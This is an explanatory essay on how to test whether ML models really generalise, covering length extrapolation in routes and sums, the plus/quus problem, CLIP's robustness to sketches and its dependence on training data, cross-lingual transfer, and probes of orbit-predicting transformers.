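Shortest-path problems make it easier to test new places and greater length separately. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on grid maps with some roads blocked. The models first learned which junctions were neighbours from random walks over all the maps. They then learned to give shortest routes on one map, as lists of compass directions. On the other maps, they found more than 90% of the shortest routes that were no longer than those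 in training. They did much worse on longer routes, even on the map used to teach them shortest routes.

The researchers tested whether the model failed on long routes because they gave it more chances to make a mistake, or because it couldn't join pieces that it could solve separately. They cut each long route in half, so that both halves were within the trained length, and asked the model for each half as a separate question.

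| Route length | Whole route right | Both halves right | Whole route right when both halves were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 steps | 77.4% | 84.6% | 81.1% |
| 31–40 steps | 53.0% | 79.6% | 58.9% |

As routes grew longer, the model solved the halves only slightly less often but whole routes much less often, even when it could solve both halves. Tong and colleagues conclude that it fails mainly at joining pieces stably. Unfamiliar output length is an unlikely cause, because the random walks had been much longer than any of the routes.

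It is less clear that the model attempted to join pieces. It had to answer directly, without planning first, and its training did not reward choosing a halfway point. It might instead have learned to head for a destination at a familiar distance, which would work for each half but fail for the whole.

Adding a few slightly longer routes of 32 or 34 steps, about 1% of the training data, raised success on 30-step routes to nearly 90%, but 30-step routes were then no longer outside the training range. Adding many shorter routes hardly helped, and adding 80-step routes made the model worse. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct routes, made training more stable but did not beat the best model trained on examples. Sampling ten routes and keeping the shortest raised accuracy at every length, but accuracy still fell as routes got longer.

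### Plus and quus

Even if a model succeeds at every length tested, its results fit more than one rule. Saul Kripke described this problem in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. In the version that Barman and colleagues use, you have never added a number as large as 57, and somebody asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", where x quus y equals x + y if both numbers are below 57, and equals 5 otherwise. Every sum you have done fits both addition and quus. The sceptic agrees that 68 and 57 add up to 125, but asks what fact about you made your word "plus" mean addition, so that you should have answered 125 rather than 5.

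One reply is that you were disposed to say 125 all along. But a disposition to add is hard to tell from a disposition to follow a version of quus with a higher threshold. Kripke also pointed out that people are disposed to make mistakes, so if dispositions fixed the rule, somebody who regularly forgot to carry would be following their own rule perfectly. A tester has the same difficulty with a model, since a wrong answer may be a mistake in addition or the correct output of some other function.

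Another reply is that addition is simpler than quus, so a learner with a sensible inductive bias will prefer it. The experiments with column numbers show that a bias can strongly affect how a model generalises. But a bias explains only why a learner continues in a particular way, and the sceptic asked what makes that way correct. Kripke's own answer was that nothing inside the individual determines this, and that a community of speakers corrects its members. Barman and colleagues note that a speaker is subject to this correction continually, while a model in a test faces only a fixed list of questions.

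Success on a finite set of longer cases does not by itself establish that a model has learned the rule. The same is true of people and pocket calculators, so this is no reason to trust models less than either. Testing is still useful because it can exclude the wrong rules a trained network is likely to compute, even though it cannot exclude every quus (a rule that matches the intended one up to some threshold and then departs from it). The most likely quus has its threshold at the longest trained length, and a test just beyond that length will expose it.

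The Neural GPU, an earlier network trained on binary arithmetic, could handle numbers of 2,000 digits, though only a few training runs achieved this. But *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* notes that all the trained models failed on some highly regular, symmetrical sums with only a few digits. The best models would have had perfect scores on a test that varied only the length. Tests on longer numbers should therefore include sums with unusual patterns, such as repeated digits and long chains of carries.

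### Right answers without the rule

Barman and colleagues also propose testing whether a model can state a rule and then use it. They paired 214 school word problems with new problems that had the same structure but a different story and numbers. In one of the school problems, a woman has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest at $2 each. The model had to write the general formula, (a − b − c)d, and then apply that formula to the paired problem, about a laboratory that sells ceramic blanks. In a separate test, it had to solve the new problem directly.

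| Model | Solves the new problem directly | Solves it with its own formula |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% |

The two models score almost equally when they answer directly, but they differ by about 15 points when they have to work through a formula, which is a good reason to run both tests. The gap does not show that the smaller model lacked a general method when it answered directly, because writing algebra is a separate skill and a wrong formula leads to a wrong answer on the second test.

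Qwen3-32B's score with its own formula fell to 43.5% when the problems contained 13-digit numbers. It had written a correct formula for 191 problems, and of these it got 181 right with the original numbers and 90 with the long ones. The researchers read this as a failure to apply the rule reliably. But the model also got only 36.4% of the long-number problems right when solving them directly, so most of the drop probably comes from difficult arithmetic rather than from failing to follow the formula.

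The test of repeated application gives the model a procedure for adding two numbers. Each step adds their last digits and the carry, writes the result in front of the answer so far, and removes those last digits. The model has to record the state after every step and then give the sum. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. It recorded the steps correctly for only 24 of the 90 five-digit sums it got right.

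Across all lengths, the model removed the last digits correctly in its records more than 99.9% of the time. But its carry was right in 49.4% of steps, about as often as if it had always written the same carry, and the digit it added to the answer was right in 14.2%. For 55900 + 40560, it wrote a zero at every step and its final record gave 100000, but it then gave the correct sum, 96460.

So Qwen3-32B was mostly not following the supplied rule, even when its answers were right. Trying to apply the rule may still have helped, since at 35 digits the model scored 39% with the rule, 26% when answering directly and 14% with an ordinary step-by-step calculation. Perhaps copying out the shrinking numbers helped it keep the digits in order.

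These numbers are not limits on current systems, because Qwen3-32B is small by the standards of 2026 and the researchers switched off its thinking mode. They also didn't test people, some of whom would surely make mistakes in a 35-digit sum. The important finding for testing is that the written steps and the final answer don't always match, so a tester has to mark both.

### Slips and missing rules

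A person who knows how to add still makes mistakes, and makes more of them on longer sums. The way a model's accuracy falls with length gives a first indication of whether its errors are of the same kind. Suppose the model uses a sound procedure and gets each column right with a fixed probability. If it gets a share a of n-digit sums right, it should get a^(m/n) of m-digit sums right. The table applies this formula to three of the results above and to Llama-3.1-70B, which Barman and colleagues also tested with the supplied rule. Each step of a route counts as a column.

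| Test | Shorter cases | Longer cases, if slips are steady | Longer cases, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, supplied rule | 90% at 5 digits | 48% at 35 digits | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, supplied rule | 82% at 5 digits | 25% at 35 digits | 0% |
| Shortest routes | 77% at 21–30 steps | 70% at 31–40 steps | 53% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary text | 76% at up to 20 digits | 65–75% at 21–22 digits | 0% |

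Qwen3-32B's decline is close to what a constant rate of slips would produce, and with 100 sums at each length the difference could be due to chance. Barman and colleagues expect a model that has the rule to decline gradually and one that lacks it to decline suddenly. By that standard Qwen3-32B has a rule for adding, but its records show that it was not the rule in the prompt. A gradual decline is therefore evidence that a model has some procedure that works at many lengths, but not of which one.

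A constant error rate per digit cannot explain Qwen3-0.6B's collapse, because one or two extra digits would add too few errors. The collapse begins just past the longest trained numbers, which suggests that the model learned some part of the task only for the lengths it was trained on. As the column numbers showed, that part need not be the rule for adding. Similarly, a person who adds perfectly on paper may fail completely at adding six-digit numbers in their head, because they cannot remember all the digits.

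A tester can check whether a model lacked working room by letting it write out its intermediate steps. In another of Barman and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B had to carry out up to five simple operations in a row on small numbers. It got 99.6% of the individual operations right when given them one at a time, but only 27.5% of the sequences right when it had to answer at once. When the prompt asked for each intermediate result, it got 97.2% right. The model could follow the procedure but had lacked room to work through it. A limit on reply length can cause the same sort of failure, so the tester should count unfinished answers separately from wrong ones.

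The wrong answers help to separate the remaining cases. If the errors are slips, most columns should be right, and the errors should appear in different places when the model tries again. Taking the most common of several answers should remove many of them. A missing or mistaken rule should produce the same error wherever a certain feature occurs, such as a carry that passes through several nines, and repeating the question will not help. Barman and colleagues' carry figures are too poor to be explained by slips. Slips fit the errors of Hu and colleagues' models well, since those models picked the right instruction and occasionally removed one digit too many.

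If the model writes out its steps, the tester can correct the first wrong line and ask it to continue from there. A model that has learned the rule but made an isolated mistake should then finish the sum correctly. One that hasn't learned the rule will probably go wrong again at the next column that needs it, and one whose answer doesn't depend on its written steps may give the same answer as before.

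## Judging transfer across image styles and across languages

In the tests on longer sums and routes, researchers knew the longest case in the training data. Nobody can state a comparable limit for a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images or trillions of words. Pencil sketches or Swahili sentences may be missing from the labelled examples for a task but common in the pretraining data. Testers therefore have to check whether the pretraining data included a style or language before they treat success on it as extrapolation.

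### How CLIP names a sketch

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, the model learned from images and the text that accompanied them on the internet. For each image, it had to pick the right text out of 32,768 randomly chosen ones, so training pushed the two lists for a matching pair closer together.

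A tester classifies a picture by writing a caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and picking the caption whose numbers best match the picture's. This method, called zero-shot classification, also works for sketches and paintings without labelled examples of either.

Networks trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet are much less accurate on drawings of the same objects. CLIP matched the accuracy of one such network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled examples. CLIP also reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on separately collected images of the same kinds of object, such as sketches and photographs taken from unusual angles, by up to 75%. OpenAI compared the older networks to students who revise only from past exam papers. CLIP did not have this advantage because it had never trained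 on the benchmark. When OpenAI fitted a classifier to ImageNet using CLIP's features, accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy on seven tests of robustness did not improve.

That experiment is good evidence that some of a model's accuracy on a benchmark is specific to that benchmark. It does not show that sketches were new to CLIP, since there are many sketches on the internet. OpenAI also reported that CLIP generalised poorly to images its training data did not cover. For example, CLIP classified only 88% of handwritten MNIST digits correctly, compared with 99.75% for people.

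In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found little sign that captions were responsible for the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. They trained one set of models on ImageNet pictures with captions and another on the same pictures with plain labels. The captioned models were no more robust, and neither set came close to CLIP. CLIP's robustness therefore had to come from its much larger collection of images.

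### Removing the closest images

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) ran a removal test on LAION-400M, this collection's public counterpart, which other researchers had used to train open versions of CLIP. They removed duplicates within it, which left about 200 million images, and then measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of training and test images.

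About 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, a standard test set, had near duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had near duplicates in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the sketches that had a near copy in LAION, but only 35% of those whose closest LAION image had a similarity of 0.38. The similar images may have helped, but this correlation alone cannot show that they did, because unusual drawings may also be harder to recognise.

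So for each test sketch, the researchers found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million images and left a collection no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet was. They added ImageNet's own images to both the full and the pruned collections, and retrained CLIP on the pruned one.

Pruning lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. The researchers compared this result with networks trained on ImageNet, whose accuracy on sketches can usually be estimated from their accuracy on ordinary photographs. An ImageNet network as accurate as the pruned CLIP on photographs should get about 14% of the sketches right. The pruned CLIP scored 30 points higher, although its closest training images were no more similar to the test images than those of the ImageNet networks,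 so near copies explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

The pruning left many drawings in the training data. If a test image was a charcoal drawing of a dog, the procedure removed drawings that closely resembled it but kept sketches of cats and chairs. It could even keep a sketch of a dog, if it was less similar to the test image than ImageNet's closest match. The result is strong evidence that CLIP was not just copying the nearest picture, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle a style it had never seen.

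### Removing the whole style

To test that, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained CLIP on photographs alone. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions (drawings, paintings and graphics with simplified textures) or ambiguous cases. They used most of these labels to train classifiers that could sort the whole collection. They then kept only the images identified as natural with 98% precision, which left 57 million photographs.

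At least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION collection, or 16 million images, were renditions. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the pruned collection from the 2023 study. The test sets were mixed too, so the researchers removed photographs from the tests of drawings and drawings from the tests of photographs. The table gives accuracy on these cleaned tests for models trained on equal numbers of images.

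| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The second row is a control, because the filter had discarded many ambiguous images along with the clear renditions, and losing those ambiguous images could have caused the low score. Adding renditions to the filtered photographs restored the missing accuracy and barely affected accuracy on photographs. The researchers also repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 to 57 million images. On most tests of renditions, the model trained on photographs reached only about 40% of the accuracy of a model trained on an equally large random selection. This held at every size, so more photographs did not close the gap.

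Most of CLIP's apparent success with drawings depended on having seen drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web data creates an "illusion" of generalisation to new styles. That is too strong if it means that no such generalisation occurs. The model trained on photographs scored 17.8% on tests with hundreds of possible answers, where random guessing would score below 1%. A model that had seen more photographs also needed fewer drawings to reach the same accuracy on drawings.

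The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible, although the 2024 paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the earlier one. CLIP can recognise a drawing without having seen a near copy of it, but it does much worse if it was trained without any drawings. Both results would follow if CLIP combined what it knew about an object from photographs with what it knew about a style from drawings of other things. Combining familiar parts in a new way would be a real achievement, but a smaller one than handling an unfamiliar style.

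### Sketches of some objects but not others

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on smaller CLIP models whose training data they assembled. They included photographs of all the objects in every model's training data but varied the drawings from model to model. They then tested every model on sketches of the same group of objects.

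| Drawings added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Other styles, such as clip art and paintings, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of some of the objects offered as answers | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of objects never offered as answers | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches of all the objects, including those tested | 44.3% |

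Training on sketches of unrelated objects together with the other styles closed about 70% of the gap between the first row and the last. This supports the idea that CLIP combines objects with styles, though imperfectly. The other styles helped even without any sketches, so variety gives some ability to handle a style that is absent from training. However, sketches were arguably not entirely new in that condition, because the other styles included quick line drawings.

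In the third row, adding sketches of some objects slightly lowered accuracy on the others. This resembles the partial-exposure test with green circles. If the training sketches show only certain objects, a model can learn that any sketch shows one of those objects, and then favour those answers at test time. Kempf and colleagues checked this by using sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, and accuracy rose by almost 9 points. These sketches came from another collection, so differences in the drawings may have contributed.

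The combination failed almost completely for Quickdraw, a set of very simple doodles. One model recognised 50.7% of the doodles of objects it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% of the doodles of other objects. It had learned to recognise doodles without connecting them to what it had learned from photographs. Kempf and colleagues found that doodles shared less internal processing with the other styles. This is consistent with the failure but does not prove that the lack of sharing caused it.

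### Distortions made to be unfamiliar

Another approach is to invent an image style that the web is unlikely to contain. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that an older robustness test used blur, noise and similar damage, which are common in web images. They designed six stranger distortions, including one that rebuilds a photograph out of small unrelated pictures and another that changes the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. They tested 58 image models and 19 people on 16 categories such as bird, boat and chair.

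One large model, first trained as a CLIP model, got 99.8% of the undistorted pictures right. Averaged over five strengths of distortion, it scored 88.2% on the checkerboards, 45.2% on the mosaics and 24.6% on pictures covered with stickers. Further training on the distortions raised these scores to 97.8%, 80.6% and 67.4%, so the distorted pictures still contained usable information. On most of the distortions, the best model matched or beat the best human observer, but people did better on the strongest version of a distortion that cut the picture into bent vertical lines.

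This is better evidence of generalisation to unfamiliar images than CLIP's scores on sketches, but only if the distortions are unfamiliar. The new test was about 70 from LAION on a standard measure of distance between image collections, compared with about 40 for the old one. That distance is an average, however, and some of the distortions may be familiar because the web contains photomosaics and glitch art. The researchers also take the models' lower accuracy as a sign that the distortions are new, but it could mean that the pictures are harder. The models and people often erred on different pictures, so equal scores do not mean that they used the same method. The researchers suspect that the models used clues from the background.

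Exposure matters for objects as well as styles. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compared accuracy on a concept with how often the concept appeared in pretraining. Models needed exponentially more examples for each equal gain in accuracy. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds five points, adding another five takes 10,000 in total. Accuracy was significantly lower on concepts that never appeared. Rare concepts may also be harder to recognise, so frequency may not explain the whole trend.

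A model may fail on a concept even when each of its parts can recognise it. Many models that discuss pictures join an image network to a language model through an adapter, a small network that converts the output of one into input for the other. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) withheld certain concepts, such as zebras, from the adapter's training. The researchers used an image network trained without captions, because CLIP's has already learned to connect pictures with words. The image network and the language model could each recognise the withheld concepts, but the combined model failed on them. An adapter can evidently work like a lookup table for the concepts it was trained on, without finding a structure common to pictures and words.

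### Learning a task in one language and doing it in another

Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer resembles recognising a dog in a sketch after seeing only photographs of dogs. Researchers take a model pretrained on text in many languages and fine-tune it on a task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, using only English examples. Then they test it on the same task in Swahili. *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) defines this kind of transfer by the absence of labelled examples in the second language. The pretraining text usually includes plenty of ordinary Swahili, so only the combination of task and language is new.

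The best-known early case is multilingual BERT, a 2018 model from Google pretrained on separate bodies of text in 104 languages. The training data did not indicate which sentences were translations of each other. In *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, Wu and Dredze (2019) still found the model competitive with the best published methods on five tasks covering 39 languages. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which differ in where they predict transfer will succeed or fail.

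| Explanation | Transfer should succeed when | Transfer should fail when |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words and scripts | the languages have many written words in common | their scripts differ |
| Text in the target language during pretraining | the model has read a lot of it | the model has read none |
| Shared representations | the model handles both languages with the same internal features | it handles each language separately |

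The explanations can all be partly right. A model needs some exposure to Swahili to learn what its words mean, and shared features could reduce how much it needs.

### Shared words and stray text

Shared spelling cannot fully explain how Multilingual BERT transfers between languages. Names, numbers and loanwords look the same in many languages, and a model could use them to link those languages. However, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, found transfer even between languages with different scripts. Transfer worked best between languages with similar grammatical structure, and the model had systematic weaknesses for certain language pairs.

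In *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (2019), Mikel Artetxe and colleagues pretrained a model on English, then froze everything except the vectors that represent words and word pieces. They learned a new set of these vectors from ordinary text in a second language. They then trained the model on a task in English, replaced the English vectors with the new ones, and tested it in the second language. The two languages shared no vocabulary inside the model, yet it performed about as well as multilingual BERT on standard tests. The frozen part had evidently learned something from English that was also useful in the second language.

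That conclusion assumes that the English text was purely English. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, found that common "English" collections contain a good deal of text in other languages. Even when its share is below 1%, which is within the error rate of language-identification programs, this text can amount to hundreds of millions of tokens. In a collection of 300 billion words, 0.1% is 300 million words, which would take about 40 years to read at 20,000 words a day.

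They also found that performance in a language correlated strongly with how much of it the model had seen. This supports the stray-text explanation, but the languages most common in English collections are often those most like English. French and German share its script and many of its words, so a model should do well in them under any of the three explanations. Comparing languages that have equal amounts of stray text but differ in how closely they resemble English would help to separate the explanations.

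Reports of transfer to a language outside the pretraining data need the same scrutiny. *Revisiting the Primacy of English* cites work in which such transfer succeeded "with few adjustments". One common adjustment is to train the model further on text in the new language, which means the model has already seen that language when it is tested.

### Features that several languages share

Early evidence for shared representations came from multilingual BERT. According to *First Align, then Predict* (2021), its lower layers bring different languages into a common form, and its upper layers then carry out the task largely independently of language. Transfer between languages depended critically on the lower layers.

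*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) looked for individual features in two newer models. Llama-3-8B learned from text that was more than 90% English, while Aya-23-8B was deliberately trained on 23 languages. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. They also trained simple classifiers to detect properties such as plural number, past tense or grammatical gender from the models' middle layers.

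For each property and language, they listed the 32 features that most affected the classifier. Up to half of these were the same across languages, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Different properties, such as masculine gender and past tense, shared on average only about 14% of their multilingual features, so the overlap between languages doesn't just come from a few features that matter for every property. The overlap between languages was about as large in Llama, which was trained mostly on English, as in Aya.

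Next, they switched off every feature that mattered in at least two languages, which reduced the classifiers' accuracy for Llama to 61% on average, close to chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of those features had nearly the same effect, reducing accuracy to 64%. If Llama had stored the information separately for each language, removing the shared features should have lowered accuracy only slightly.

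Those accuracies measure the added classifiers, not the model's own writing, so Brinkmann and colleagues also changed features while Llama was translating between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature often made Llama write a plural instead of a singular, or the past instead of the present, and usually didn't affect the other properties. For some properties, changing one feature was not enough. The researchers had to choose the settings by hand, and values far outside the normal range sometimes produced nonsense.

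These experiments favour shared representations over separate ones for each language. The autoencoder may exaggerate the sharing, since it was trained mostly on English text and could have missed features specific to other languages. However, the researchers checked that it could reconstruct the model's states for other languages. Shared grammatical features also don't imply that the model follows a rule for every choice. A model could have one general feature for "plural" and still choose an unfamiliar noun's ending by the noun's resemblance to known words, much as GPT-J seemed to do with -ity and -ness.

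Anthropic reported similar sharing for meanings in March 2025. Its researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced which features led to the answer. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, along with features for the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the feature for opposites with one for synonyms, the model gave synonyms instead in each language. The proportion of features shared between languages was also more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. All three languages were common in the training data, so the finding explains how transfer could work between familiar languages, but not whether it would work the same way for a language the model had barely seen.

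### Learning a language from a grammar book

Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, is a better test of that. In a 2024 benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues put a Kalamang grammar book in a model's prompt and asked it to translate between Kalamang and English. Models could translate with the book's help, which attracted attention because they seemed able to learn a language by reading its rules.

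A grammar book contains explanations of the rules and many example sentences with translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, examined which of these helped models translate, and found that almost all the improvement came from the translated examples. The same was true for Nepali and Guarani, which appeared infrequently in the models' training data. Fine-tuning an ordinary translation model gave results comparable to those of a language model with the grammar book.

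Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that the models could use the grammatical explanations effectively. The models may still have learned some grammar rather than just copied from similar sentences. The examples follow the same rules that the book explains, and a model might work out the word order from them, as people often do. To test whether a model can apply a written rule, a tester could withhold all the examples that show a particular construction, leave its explanation in the prompt, and ask for new sentences that need it. The results are also for models from 2024, and current ones may be able to do more with a grammar book.

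### Checking a claim of transfer

Anyone assessing such a claim should first estimate how much of the supposedly new style or language the model has seen. If the training data are public, a classifier can sort them, and the tester should report the number of examples as well as the percentage. Even a good classifier misses cases. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimated the share of renditions in LAION at 7.9% with a strict setting and 13.9% with a looser one. To build a collection free of drawings, keeping only clear photographs is therefore safer than deleting only clear drawings. If the training data are secret, the tester should assume that the model has seen any style or language that is common online.

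The next step is to retrain without that exposure, alongside an equally large control that includes it. When retraining is too expensive, the tester can compare existing models with different exposure. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) did this for models that analyse tissue images. One of them, Midnight-12k, had a large lead on a test built from TCGA, the public collection of cancer data that had supplied all of the model's training images. On another test, adding TCGA cases improved its result by a factor of 2.5. But a control model trained on everyday photographs also improved, by a factor of 1.21, so part of the gain came from the TCGA cases being easier. Another model trained only on TCGA improved by a factor of only 1.35, and Midnight-12k still led when the TCGA cases were left out. The researchers concluded that the overlap had increased Midnight-12k's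 lead but had not created it.

It also helps to compare near and distant targets, including some that are near in one way and distant in another. Hindi and Urdu have almost the same everyday grammar but different scripts, while English and Turkish share most of an alphabet but differ greatly in grammar. If a model transfers well between Hindi and Urdu and badly between English and Turkish, shared spelling is a poor explanation. This comparison is fair only if the amounts of pretraining text are similar. For images, doodles are a harder target than clip art, and a claim about "drawings" should cover both.

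Finally, the tester can check whether the model succeeds because test cases resemble its training examples or because it has learned the underlying structure. If accuracy falls steadily as the nearest training example becomes less similar, as CLIP's did on sketches, this suggests that the model relies on resemblance, provided the less similar cases are not also harder for people. The best questions for testing structure are those that a word-by-word reading gets wrong. The German sentence "Den Hund beißt der Mann" means that the man bites the dog, because "den" marks the dog as the object. A model that translates each word and assumes English word order will answer that the dog bites the man, which is also the more familiar event. If a model interprets many such sentences correctly, with different nouns and verbs, it is probably using the case marking.

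## Checking what the model computes inside

The tests described so far use only a model's answers. They can show which of two methods the model uses only if the tester has thought of both and found questions to which the methods give different answers. Researchers can also train the model a little further on a new task and see how it generalises, or examine and change the numbers inside it. They have tried both approaches on planetary orbits and on addition, where the correct rule is known.

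### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would go. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns something like Newton's law.

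They trained a model with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It received the planets' positions at regular intervals and had to predict the next ones. It predicted very well, with a squared error about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position. Its R², the share of the variation that its predictions accounted for, was above 0.9999, but repeating the last position would score about 0.998, because planets move little between observations.

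Vafa and colleagues devised the inductive bias probe to find out what the model had learned. In one of their simpler examples, a counter moves along a row of five squares, starting from the first. A model has learned to continue sequences of the moves "left", "right" and "stay".

1. The researchers decide what the model ought to keep track of, which they call the state. Here it is the counter's current square. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end on square 2, so they lead to the same state.
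2. They give each square a random label, 0 or 1, and label 100 sequences according to the square on which each one ends.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the model on those 100 examples.
4. They record the labels that the copy gives to other sequences.
5. They repeat this with new random labels, 100 times in all.

A copy that generalises by square should give the same label to any two sequences that end on the same square, and often different labels to sequences that end on different squares. The researchers score both tendencies on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. A transformer that always chose legal moves scored 0.48 for treating the same square alike and 0.68 for telling different squares apart. An LSTM, an older type of network, also chose only legal moves but scored 0.78 and 0.92.

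For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the orbit model on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of this state. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

They also fine-tuned the model to predict the force of gravity itself, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted the model's predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

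A light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass, and the force cannot be calculated without the mass. To make the test fair, Vafa and colleagues gave the model two true force values from each test system, so that only the distance still varied. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better. They conclude that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five formulas are weak evidence for that, because a program that fits a formula to poor predictions will partly fit their errors, which vary from sample to sample. The poor predictions are better evidence that the model had not learned to generalise by force.

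As a check, the researchers ran the same search on a method that was given the true state and predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. The search found Newton's law all five times, even though the method, like the copier in the squares example, has no formula for what it predicts. The inductive bias probe therefore tests whether a model compares cases by the right quantities, and a model could pass it without having learned a rule.

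A model can score poorly on the probe and still have learned something useful. Vafa and colleagues also trained models on the board game Othello, and the models' top choices were legal moves more than 99% of the time. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, the models often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one. The models seemed to track enough of the board to choose a legal move. Although the transformer scored poorly on the probe, its training on Othello moves helped it learn to judge which colour had more pieces. After fine-tuning on that task, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a copy that had the same fine-tuning but no earlier training.

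### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit model's failure to how its input positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and treated every bin as a separate symbol. At the start of training, the model had no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. GPT-2 had the same difficulty with numbers when researchers withheld a block of sums.

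Liu and colleagues examined the published orbit model with a linear probe, a formula fitted after training that estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. The best probe recovered the planet's coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and in the recovered coordinates a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. The gravitational force depends on the planet's distance from the sun, which is hard to compute without an accurate position.

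Using fewer bins improved the map. In a simpler test with one coordinate, doubling the number of bins meant the model needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Vafa and colleagues had tried giving the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins, and found that this worked less well. When Liu and colleagues did the same, small errors built up from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to predict from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

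The model still didn't represent forces precisely. It could see up to 100 past positions, which is enough to fit an ellipse and continue along it. Newton's method needs only two positions. Without gravity, a planet would repeat its last step exactly, and gravity bends the path:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

Liu and colleagues therefore trained models that received only the last two positions as input and used linear probes to look for the force and the measurements of the ellipse.

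| Positions the model can see | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

An R² of 0.9 leaves about 100 times as much of the variation unexplained as an R² of 0.999. The model with the short view represented forces, as Newton did, and the one with the long view represented ellipses, as Kepler did. The model with the long view also predicted more accurately, probably because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone who chose between the two models by accuracy would have picked the one that represented forces less well.

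Vafa and colleagues' model therefore failed under one way of presenting the data, which does not show that transformers cannot represent forces. But Liu and colleagues made the problem easier. Every planet in their data orbited a sun of the same mass, so the force per unit of planetary mass depended only on the planet's position, and the models never had to learn the role of the sun's mass. Liu and colleagues also suggest that a model using forces would work better in situations unlike its training data. Giving the planet a sudden push halfway through its orbit could test this, because the law of gravity would still hold after the planet left its old ellipse.

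### Adding on a circle

The most complete account of how a trained network computes its answers is for addition with remainders. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The model learned from a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

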